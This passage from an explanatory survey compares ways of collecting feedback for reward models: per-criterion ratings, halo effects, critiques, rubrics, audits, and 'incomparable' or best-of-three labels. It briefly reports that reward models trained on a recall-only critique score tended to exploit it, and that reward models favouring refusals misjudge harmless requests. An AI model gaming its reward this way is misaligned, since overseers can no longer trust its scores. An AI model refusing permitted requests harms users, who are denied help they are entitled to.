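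Random questions determine which criterion annotators consider, but annotators can miss a fault even when asked about it. The workers in the tone experiment answered direct questions about factual errors and still missed most of the errors in assertive responses. In the formula, c_k would then depend on the tone of x.

The researchers acknowledge that the human labels from *CLImage* are too complex to fit any of the standard assumptions, including theirs. Their method still worked best on those labels. With the 20 CIFAR classes, it reached 20.1% accuracy using one type of network, while none of nine other methods exceeded 8.1%. So a method can be useful even when its assumption is false, but its proof of consistency no longer applies.

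A developer can design a recording rule that is not uniform. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a computer to group similar photographs and gave each group a fixed list of four class names. For each photograph, an AI model that can read images then ruled out one name on its group's list. They estimated the resulting rule from five photographs per class with known labels.

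With the 10 CIFAR classes, one correction method reached 81% accuracy on these labels, compared with 65% on artificial uniform labels and 39% on human ones. With 100 classes, it reached 47%, compared with 6% on uniform labels. Restricting the options makes each record more informative, because fewer true classes could have produced it. But each label also gives some information about which cluster the photograph came from, so some of the gain may come from the software that sorted the photographs. Mai and colleagues did not collect designed labels from people. Their theory assumes that the rule doesn't depend on the individual photograph, which they describe as a working hypothesis that holds for most of the data.

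A developer could adapt this design by showing annotators a short list of criteria that varies with the type of request. For questions about medicines, for example, the list might always be accuracy, missing warnings and clarity. The developer would then know which reasons annotators could choose from, but a fault outside the list would never be recorded.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

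An annotator may also record a reason that played no part in the choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what causes their own judgments and instead give a reason that seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

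Position may also affect feedback on chatbots. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators remembered it better. If memory was the cause, the written reasons would not show it, because annotators would name some quality of the response instead.

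Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that position may have affected choices in the stocking study only indirectly. Shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the best so far. If so, a shopper who said the last pair seemed better was correctly reporting the immediate cause of the choice. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that reports are more reliable when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. On that view, annotators should note problems as they read, before they choose.

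Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested stated reasons more directly, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some cited features that their original choice lacked, such as earrings.

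These explanations cannot have been the real reasons, but that doesn't show that people also invent reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs. How well people remember a choice also depends on how they are questioned. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Such interviews would be too slow for tens of thousands of comparisons, but a developer could use them on a small sample to check the reasons that annotators usually write.

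Asking for reasons can also change the judgment itself. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the workers who checked for specific errors also gave overall scores. For almost every kind of error, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of workers who had not seen the list of errors. A recording rule measured with a detailed form may therefore not apply to annotators who only pick a winner.

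Even an accurate reason can reflect the way the developer asked for the judgment. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of people chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other participants were given the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

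The researchers called this the prominence effect. People give more weight to the most important criterion when they choose between options than when they set an exact trade-off. The option that is better on that criterion is also easy to justify. An annotator who picks the safer answer and names safety may thus be giving the real reason, but might still be willing to give up less accuracy for safety than the choice suggests.

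It isn't clear whether choosing or filling in a cost comes closer to people's real values. Filling in a cost may draw too much attention to money because the answer has to be an amount. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, attribute the prominence effect mainly to a difference between qualitative tasks, such as choosing, and quantitative ones, such as setting a price. Most preference data come from choices.

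Developers' instructions can strengthen the effect. The HelpSteer2 guidelines ranked instruction-following first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity, and told annotators to settle trade-offs in favour of the higher-ranked criterion. Annotators who follow such a ranking will choose by the top criterion and name it as their reason. Their reasons would be accurate and fairly predictable, but would mostly reflect the developer's ranking rather than how the annotators themselves would have weighed the criteria.

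## What is gained by asking about every criterion

A developer who asks annotators about every criterion doesn't need to know how they would choose just one. In the 1,000-response example, separate questions about errors and harmful advice would identify all 100 responses with both faults. A reward model trained on the answers would learn the right penalties of 1, 3 and 4, and the reversal would disappear. But annotators would have to give 2,000 answers instead of 1,000, or 14,000 for the 14 harm categories in GLiGuard's data. Ticking reason tags takes less work, though an unticked tag is harder to interpret than a "no". The extra answers are worth collecting only if they contain information that a single label lacks.

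### Ratings on a fixed scale

The most direct method is to have annotators give a number for each criterion. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with a written description of each level. Developers train a reward model to predict each rating and then combine the predictions into one reward, usually with a weighted sum.

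In the medicine example, the ratings would recover the differences of 2, −1 and 0.5 on accuracy, safety and tone, but not the weight of each criterion. Overall comparisons could then supply the weights, because the earlier equations for finding them treated these differences as known. In theory, a developer should therefore want both kinds of data.

Annotators can also judge parts of a response. In *LexReward* (2026), Cai, Dai and colleagues credit 2023 work by Wu, Hu and colleagues with helping to move feedback from whole responses to particular types of error and segments of text. With such feedback, a developer would know that a response contained harmful advice and which sentence contained it.

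Ratings and preferences are hard to compare fairly because most data sets contain only one of them. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated both responses on all five criteria and then said which was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models on these data, about 7,000 pairs, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

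| Training data | Overall | Hard chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 |
| Preferences | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Preferences with their strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 |

The researchers multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of each preference, so that clear preferences counted for more. With this change, training on preferences worked almost as well as training on ratings. Rating five criteria instead of one helped slightly on hard chat questions but not overall. Combining ratings with preferences gave the best result.

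The experiment is a weak test of whether separate ratings recover missing criteria. RewardBench checks only whether a reward model scores the better response higher, so a model can do well even if its scores don't reflect why that response is better. Safety was not one of the five criteria, and the data contained no unsafe content. The experiment therefore didn't test accurate but dangerous answers, for which a second rating should matter most.

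Ratings also let a developer discard all responses below a chosen level, because a predicted 1 for correctness has the same meaning for every question. Bradley-Terry scores only allow comparisons between responses to the same question.

### Separate ratings and the halo effect

The four additional criteria may have added little because annotators didn't judge them separately. Someone who likes a response overall may rate it highly on every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human ratings since 1920.

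In the human ratings for *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness correlated 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. If the differences between responses are as strongly correlated as the ratings, estimating separate weights for helpfulness and correctness would take about nine times as many comparisons as it would if the two were uncorrelated.

Ratings for correctness and helpfulness can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because the *HelpSteer* guidelines allow a single defect to lower both. A response that attempts the wrong task gets the lowest score for correctness, and one that misses the point of the request gets the lowest score for helpfulness. The low correlation for verbosity also shows that annotators did not give every criterion the same score.

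A low correlation also does not prove that annotators judged a criterion independently, because their ratings may just be noisy. According to *Poolwise* (2026), the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator, measured against the others, was 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. Most responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.63 out of 4, so annotators had few real differences to detect. Averaging more annotators' ratings would reduce the noise but cost more.

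AI raters' scores on different criteria can also be highly correlated. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests to chatbots. Its factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that could explain the ratings, implies a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. The implied correlation between correctness and safety is only 0.18, perhaps because few of the requests raised safety issues. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between most criteria for several popular AI judges on the same benchmark.

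Measuring the halo effect requires separating it from the tendency of good texts to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) does this for student essays by fitting a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. If a rater's remaining errors on different criteria rise and fall together, that suggests a halo effect.

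On one set of English essays, the median correlation between these errors was 0.19 for AI judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for AI judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. But when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human scores alone, the human figures were between 0 and 0.26. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for AI judges and people, had suggested that the AI judges had at least as much halo. He therefore considers it unresolved whether AI judges or humans have more.

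A test of scoring criteria separately gave a clearer result. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper AI judges score each of five criteria in a separate call, without their other scores in the context. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. A developer could do the same with people by assigning each criterion to a different annotator, though several people would then have to read every response.

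Asking an AI judge about each criterion separately is cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models answer the same 5,003 questions, each about one criterion of one text. The full set cost about $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and under $2 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

However, the AI judges often disagreed with people. On a sample of HelpSteer2 responses, the three models matched the rounded average human rating 39%, 47% and 55% of the time, while a baseline that gave every response the same ratings matched it 60% of the time. This was partly because the AI judges were generally stricter than people. They also agreed with one another much more than with the human ratings (0.66 against 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to make the same mistakes, so adding more AI judges would do little to correct them. Asking about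 one criterion at a time did not remove this pattern.

The choice of criteria also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that AI judges agree most about explicit, observable features, such as whether a response refuses a violent request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends asking human annotators about narrower criteria such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written" instead of "high quality", and letting them say that they cannot judge.

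Even strongly correlated ratings can be useful. If accurate answers are almost always safe, a separate safety rating will usually add nothing. But the developer needs it to identify the rare answer that is accurate and dangerous, which works only if annotators judge safety separately from accuracy.

### Critiques in the annotator's own words

A written critique lets annotators raise any criterion, including one that the developer did not think of. Developers can use these critiques to train a reward model to write its own. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the annotators' justifications and then name the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for the same model trained to give only the number of the better response. The researchers suspect that the model learned the reasons for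 a preference better from the labels than from people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 free-form examples, and that more structured critiques might give a different result.

A developer can instead use human critiques to check a model's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually reward these models only for choosing correctly, and a random guess is correct half the time. In one example, the model correctly prefers an answer about the French Revolution but praises its structure, whereas the human annotator had objected to historical errors in the other answer.

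To see how often this happens, the researchers compared models' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the main arguments from both and measure their overlap. When a model chose correctly, its critique failed to match the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a reward model. But on mathematical problems, models almost never reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The overlap method was correct for 45 of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled themselves.

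The model's reason can be sound even when it doesn't match the annotators' reason, because HelpSteer3 annotators wrote only a sentence or two and may have left out a real fault that the model named. In the 1,000-response example, two annotators who both followed the 80/20 rule would name different faults in 32% of the responses that had both faults, and by this test one of their critiques would be flawed each time.

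The researchers then added the match to the training reward:

- A wrong choice earns 0.
- A right choice earns 1.
- A right choice with a matching critique earns 1 + λ, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

A critique matches if its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's arguments that the human also made, and R is the share of the human's arguments that the model made. Suppose the annotator named only a factual error. A model that names the error and a missing warning has P = 1/2 and R = 1, so F1 is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If it also correctly names a rude tone, P falls to 1/3, F1 falls to exactly 0.5, and it loses the bonus. Training on this reward can therefore lead a model to omit the criteria that annotators omit. Using R alone would avoid this, but the researchers found that models tended to exploit it.

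Training with the bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper reports 64.8% for the model trained with the bonus, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%.) When the researchers used each reward model to train a chatbot, four AI judges preferred the chatbot whose reward model was trained with the bonus in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%. The bonus made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter model. The method also requires collecting human critiques.

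An AI model can also write the critiques. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach for *RationalRewards*, a reward model for generated images. They told an AI model which of two images people had preferred and asked it to justify the choice on up to four criteria, such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality. They kept only the critiques from which the AI model could identify the preferred image without being told, about 72% of them. A model trained on these critiques predicted human preferences with 64.2% accuracy on one benchmark, against 57.4% for a model trained on critiques written without knowledge of the preference.

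This method produces scores on every criterion without asking people for reasons, but passing the filter doesn't show that the scores are right. If an image is better in both composition and lettering, a critique that mentions only lettering can pass. Knowing the winner could also create a halo effect. In the medicine example, an AI model told that people preferred answer A might overlook the missing warning, because that fault doesn't help explain the preference.

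### Rubrics and rules

Developers can also write the criteria down once and have an AI model apply them to every response. Such a list, with a description of what each score means, is called a rubric. Developers now use rubrics in benchmarks and as training rewards.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, used a rubric of ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination and protecting privacy. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated both responses in about 70,000 comparisons on every rule. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict the ten ratings and combined them with the weights

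wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / (e^(−H₁/2) + … + e^(−H₁₀/2)),

where Hₖ is the entropy of the ratings on rule k. Entropy is low when most ratings are the same and high when they are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with lower entropy therefore get more weight. The researchers chose this formula because the low-entropy rules had agreed more often with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules.

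The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks. The last column covers harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, so a reward model that prefers refusals scores badly there. All the reward models in the table started from the same weights.

| Reward | All safety tasks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single score learned from comparisons | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4 | 53.6 |
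| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5 | 70.4 |
| Ten rules, entropy weights | 88.5 | 72.4 |

Rating all ten rules improved accuracy most on harmless requests, where safety rewards often go wrong. But with a different starting model, a reward that weighted the ten rules equally scored 77.7% on all the safety tasks, less than the 79.3% of a model trained on overall comparisons. Weighting the rules by entropy raised the score to 83.1%, so the benefit of more ratings depended on how they were combined.

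Entropy is also an unreliable guide to a rule's value. A rule that every response satisfies has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, although it cannot distinguish between responses. A rule that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one has the highest entropy possible for two scores, yet it is always right. Li and colleagues prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule that fails to favour better responses. They call such a rule "maximally entropic", but high entropy alone does not make a rule uninformative. The case for the formula therefore rests on the observed correlation, which may not hold for other rules.

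These weights are the same for every comparison. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, RuleAdapter, which trains a second model to select the relevant rules for each input. The second model requires extra training data and computation, and if it misses the rule that covers a harm, that harm goes unrecorded.

*LexReward* tests a rubric on legal questions in Chinese. The rubric covers writing style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. Cai and colleagues scored several models' answers on each dimension, turned the scores into comparisons, and trained a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each dimension. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot, and compared the results with training that rewarded only a correct final answer or, for style, similarity to a reference text.

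On the test of legal elements, the rubric-based reward raised the average score from 60.6 to 66.7, while the final-answer reward raised it only to 60.9. The rubric-based reward raised the overall score for reasoning from 56.0 to 56.4, while the final-answer reward lowered it to 55.3. With the final-answer reward, the score for the judgment itself rose from 36.1 to 37.6, but the score for citing the right statutes fell from 39.4 to 37.9. One would expect this pattern when the reward doesn't depend on how the chatbot reached its answer.

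The advantage over ordinary preference data is less clear. Cai and colleagues used reward models to select the best of five answers. On legal elements, the answers chosen by a general-purpose reward model trained on far more data scored 68.0, compared with 66.3 for the specialised model and 60.3 for the rubric itself. On reasoning, the specialised model was only slightly ahead, 50.5 to 50.2. Enough general preference data can apparently make up for the lack of a specialised rubric on these tasks.

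Scoring several criteria protected against choosing the wrong one. Answers selected only for their treatment of statutes scored 60.0 on legal elements, almost as high as answers selected with the full rubric for that dimension. Answers selected only for their treatment of the parties scored 49.6, the same as the average of the five models that wrote the answers. A developer who did not already know that statutes mattered most would have needed the other criteria.

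Keeping the scores separate also helped. When Cai and colleagues merged the three reward models into one by adding each one's changes to the original model, accuracy on style fell from 81.8% to 69.8%.

### Criteria missing from the list

A rubric collects no judgments on a criterion that its author forgot. If the rubric for medical answers doesn't ask about missing warnings, annotators may answer every question correctly and still leave no record of the fault. Training on their scores could then make the fault worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

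A longer list makes such a gap less likely but does not rule it out. For *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes. They then had an AI model mark the ones that applied to each of 10,277 paintings. People could hardly answer that many questions about each painting. The list still depends on which attributes the experts thought of.

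Developers can find missing criteria by studying failures. For *LexReward*, legal experts listed the requirements of a good answer, then compared models' answers with reference answers to find errors that their list did not cover. They added what they found to the rubric. A chatbot trained on that rubric may develop new faults, so the experts would have to examine its answers too.

Another safeguard is to keep asking which response is better overall. Suppose two responses have identical ratings on every criterion, but annotators choose one of them 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their rewards differ by about 0.85, which the ratings don't account for. If the preferred responses in many such pairs contain warnings and the others don't, the developer has found a missing criterion. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with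 equal helpfulness ratings. Some of these preferences may reflect differences too small for a five-point scale, and others another criterion.

Overall labels can also fill part of the gap during training. Zhang and colleagues found that learning overall and criterion scores from shared features improved both. But if annotators don't notice that a warning is missing, their overall choices won't reveal the omission either, so someone with the relevant expertise would have to look for it.

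### Auditing a random sample

The fix that requires the least annotation is to record one reason for every response and ask about all the criteria only for a random sample. With 14 harm categories, recording one reason for each of 1,000 responses and asking about every category for 200 of them would take 3,800 answers, compared with 14,000 for asking about every category for all 1,000.

In the 1,000-response example, an audit of 200 would find about 20 responses with both faults. The developer could then check how often annotators had recorded the harm in those responses. The true rate is 20%, and the standard error of the estimate is

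√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

An estimate of 11% or 29% would therefore not be unusual. To see what such an error does to the reward, let p be the estimated rate. For a response with both faults, the reward model predicted a record of error with probability 0.8 and of harm with probability 0.2. Dividing each by its own recording rate gives

penalty = 1 × 0.8/(1 − p) + 3 × 0.2/p.

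The correct value of p, 0.2, gives the true penalty of 4. An estimate of 0.29 gives 3.2, and one of 0.11 gives more than 6. Both penalties are inaccurate, but they exceed the penalty of 3 for harmful advice alone, so adding an error no longer improves the score. If the estimate were as high as 0.38, the penalty would be 2.9, and adding an error would again improve the score slightly.

The audit gives a more precise estimate of how common harm is. On its own, it would estimate the true rate of 20% with a standard error of 2.8 points. The other records can reduce that error. They list harm for 12% of responses and an error for 38%. If, as before, annotators notice every fault and record only real ones, all of the 12% are harmful and any other harm must be among the 38%. The audit would include about 76 responses from that second group, of which about 16 would also be harmful. The developer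 then has to estimate only the harmful share of that group, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Without an audit, the records were compatible with any harm rate from 12% to 50%.

An audit can also show whether responses with predictions of 0.8 for error and 0.2 for harm all have both faults or only one each. Answers on every criterion for a few dozen such responses would usually be enough to tell.

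If the developer audited 200 of the 500 responses with a recorded fault, about 40 would have both faults, and the standard error of the recording rate would fall from 9 points to about 6. But this audit would miss faults in responses that annotators had wrongly recorded as clean. The developer could instead sample responses with recorded faults at a higher rate than those recorded as clean, and weight the results to correct for the difference.

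Small audits also cannot measure every part of a complicated recording rule. Fourteen harm categories form 91 pairs, and a pair that occurs in 1% of responses would appear about twice in an audit of 200 responses. The developer would have to assume a simpler pattern, such as annotators always naming certain harms over others.

The auditors must be better at finding faults than the original annotators. In the experiment on confident language, workers missed most factual errors in assertive responses even when asked about them directly. An audit by similar workers would miss many of the same errors, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the original records were nearly complete.

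No published experiment appears to test this kind of audit on preference data with one recorded reason, but in a related experiment, Sunkavalli used human scores to adjust AI judges' marks on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The typical error was 191 points without adjustment. Subtracting each judge's average bias reduced it to 167 when the bias was estimated from 10 essays, and to 160 when it was estimated from 100. A small sample thus corrected much of the judges' excess strictness, but not their disagreements with people about particular essays.

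The experiment on matching critiques is closer to an audit, because the researchers also tried using human critiques for only part of the data. They first gave the bonus for matching critiques where human critiques existed, and elsewhere rewarded only the right choice. This worked worse than giving no bonus, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals. They then trained a second model on the part with human critiques to predict the bonus for the rest, and the results were similar to those with human critiques for all the data. For an audit, this suggests using the sample to correct the labels on every response, instead of scoring the audited responses by a different formula.

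The second model became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed during training, unless the researchers kept updating it on new critiques scored against human ones. A developer who relies on an audit would probably have to repeat it as the chatbot changes, because a recording rate measured on old responses may not apply to new ones.

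## What is gained by changing the comparison itself

Separate ratings, critiques and audits all require someone to judge named criteria. A developer can instead change what annotators compare, or which answers they may give, without naming any criteria. For example, annotators might pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two, or be allowed not to choose. Such changes can identify something that ordinary comparisons cannot, though rarely an individual criterion.

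### Letting annotators say that they cannot choose

A forced choice doesn't show whether the annotator had to make a trade-off, which is why answer A won 65% of the picks in both medicine pairs. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because a tie can mean either that the answers are equally good or that each is much better in a different way.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, separate these two meanings. Annotators may prefer A, prefer B, call the two equal, or call them incomparable. Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the contributions of the d criteria to A's advantage, so that each already includes the criterion's weight, and let m be their average. The conflict between the criteria is

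conflict = √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²).

Each possible answer then gets a score:

- "A is better": (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- "B is better": −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- "Equal": α
- "Incomparable": γ × conflict + β

The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers. The constants α and β describe how readily annotators call responses equal or incomparable, and γ describes how strongly they react to conflict. The table applies the formula to the two medicine pairs, with α = 0.2, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. The last four columns are percentages.

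| Contributions of accuracy, safety and tone | Conflict | A | B | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, −0.8, 0.2 | 1.41 | 25 | 14 | 23 | 38 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.28 | 30 | 17 | 27 | 26 |

In both pairs, 65% of the annotators who pick a response still pick A. But the pairs now differ in how often annotators answer "incomparable", so the labels contain information about the trade-off that a forced choice would have lost.

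How much of the judgment an "incomparable" option recovers depends on the number of criteria. Suppose only accuracy and safety matter, and they contribute 1.2 and −0.8. The developer can calculate their sum, 0.4, from the ratio of A picks to B picks. A developer who knows the three constants can also calculate the conflict from the share of "incomparable" answers. The conflict is 1.41, so the contributions differ by 2. Only 1.2 and −0.8 have that sum and difference, but the developer can't tell which number belongs to accuracy.

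Drago and colleagues prove that, with enough variety in the pairs, the same uncertainty about order applies to the whole data set, so the developer learns two criteria without learning which is which. The data also determine α and β, but not γ. If γ is 0.5 but the developer assumes it is 1, the contributions will seem to differ by 1 instead of 2, and the developer will estimate them as 0.7 and −0.3. With enough votes, a pair known to differ only in accuracy would settle both the order and γ, because the developer would know that safety contributed nothing.

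The proof assumes that each contribution is a weighted sum of k known features of the response. The pairs must then include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences in those features. That is 55 differences for 10 features, but about 2.1 million for an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

With three or more criteria, the developer can't recover the individual criteria even if they know γ. The probabilities depend only on the sum of the contributions and the conflict, and infinitely many rotations of the criteria leave both unchanged. For example, the developer could replace each contribution with twice the average contribution minus the original one. Suppose A is better than B only in tone, by 0.6. The average across accuracy, safety and tone is 0.2, so their new contributions are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. The sum is still 0.6 and the conflict is still 0.49. Making this replacement in every pair would leave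 all the predicted answers the same.

This limits which chatbots a developer can train from the learned criteria. The overall reward is safe to use because it is the sum of the contributions, but ordinary comparisons already identify it. The extra labels are meant to help a developer who wants several chatbots that balance the criteria differently. A chatbot is Pareto optimal if no other could do better on one criterion without doing worse on another.

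With two criteria, any chatbot that maximises a weighted average of the learned criteria also maximises some weighted average of the true ones, though it may not be the average the developer intended. With γ set to 1 instead of 0.5, putting all the weight on one learned criterion amounts to putting 75% on one true criterion and 25% on the other. The developer would then never find the chatbots that favour one criterion more strongly than that.

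With three criteria, the result can be worse. After the replacement described above, the learned version of tone equals two-thirds of accuracy plus two-thirds of safety minus one-third of tone. A chatbot trained on it alone would score lower when its tone improved. Drago and colleagues prove that weights fairly close to equal still give Pareto-optimal results. For more extreme weights, they show only that no alternative could beat the chatbot on all three criteria by more than a quarter of the largest range of any criterion.

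Annotators should usually answer "incomparable" when the criteria conflict strongly, but should prefer a response that is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. With two criteria, the formula meets both requirements for any γ between 0 and 0.71, but with four or more, no value of γ works. The formula measures how much the contributions differ in size, so being far better on one criterion and equal on the rest also counts as a conflict.

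Some evidence suggests that people would use the extra answer, "incomparable", as intended. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 experiment in which people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. But an annotator may also answer "incomparable" because the request is ambiguous or the text is too technical, and the model would treat this as a conflict between criteria. Drago and colleagues illustrate their theory in a simulated grid world, which cannot show how often human annotators would give the answer for these other reasons.

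Even if the criteria remain unknown, the "incomparable" label could help a developer decide which pairs need more feedback. When many annotators call a pair incomparable, the developer could ask separate questions about accuracy and safety. Drago and colleagues also describe an alternative by Mu and colleagues, who tell the annotator how much weight to give each objective and then ask which option is better. This can reveal the whole range of trade-offs, but the annotator must apply numerical weights to criteria that are hard to measure.

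### Choosing the best of three

Annotators' disagreements may follow a pattern. For instance, people who like one blunt answer may like other blunt answers. Giving each response a range of scores, as distributional preference learning does, doesn't record this pattern. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies what a developer must ask annotators to detect it.

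They assume that the values people give to a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and a correlation for each pair. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good on average and equally divisive. A and B are both blunt, and their values have a correlation of 0.8, while C is gentle and its value is unrelated to theirs. Each response then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same would be true if A and B were uncorrelated, so pairwise votes cannot reveal the correlation.

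When annotators pick the best of all three responses, the votes depend on the correlation between A and B. With no correlation, each response would win a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, C wins about 43% of the time and A and B win about 29% each, because people who dislike bluntness mostly choose C, while those who like it split their votes between A and B.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this problem also arises when the averages differ. With three or more items, any set of averages and correlations predicts exactly the same pairwise choices as infinitely many other sets.

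The proof that triples are enough uses geometry. Only the differences between the three values affect the choice, so each person's values correspond to a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of responses, divide the plane into six slices, and each slice contains the people with one ranking. Pairwise choices show how many people are on each side of each line. The correlations depend on the angles between the lines. The developer can calculate these angles from the number of people in each slice.

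Choosing the best of three isn't quite enough for this when there are only three responses. It gives two independent percentages, but the model has four unknowns even after fixing the scale. The proof therefore also uses pairwise choices, through the identity

P(A over B over C) = P(B over C) − P(B is the best of the three).

A developer could show an annotator three responses and ask for the best, then for the better of the other two. Rankings of every set of three are enough to identify the averages and correlations for any number of responses, except for an overall scale and any amount that a person adds to all the responses equally.

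The method needs a lot of data because every pair of responses must appear together in some of the tasks. Halving the error requires about four times as many appearances. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, and a task with three responses covers three of them, so covering each pair once would take at least 166,500 tasks. The method is more practical for a fixed list of films than for chatbot responses, which annotators often see only once. To use it for chatbot responses, a developer would have to assume that similar responses have similar correlations.

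Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the approach by giving each model a person's ranking of four items and having it predict which of two other items the person would prefer. The table shows median accuracy in percent. The single-score model has no correlations, and the other two models differ only in whether they learned from pairs or triples.

| Data | Single score per item | Correlations learned from pairs | Correlations learned from triples |
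|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, strong correlations | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Simulated, random averages and correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Sushi, every person ranked every item | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |

In the simulation with equal averages, the model could learn only from triples. On real data, triples were better than pairs for learning correlations, but the model trained on them beat the single-score model in only one of 16 versions of the data sets, by 2 points. It matched the single-score model in 14 versions and lost by 1 point in the other. The researchers attribute the similar results to large differences in average popularity, which already predict most choices.

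Correlations matter more when a developer selects several items together. In the sushi data, the single-score model's best menu of two was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The model trained on triples replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people and appeals more to those who care less for tuna. A developer offering users two styles of answer could make a similar choice. The correlations still wouldn't explain why people like a style, so someone would have to read the responses to find that A and B were both blunt.

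### Comparing a response with two fixed standards

Another option is to ask about one response at a time. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) do this to separate a response's average value from how much people disagree about it. They assume that the values people give a response are normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s.

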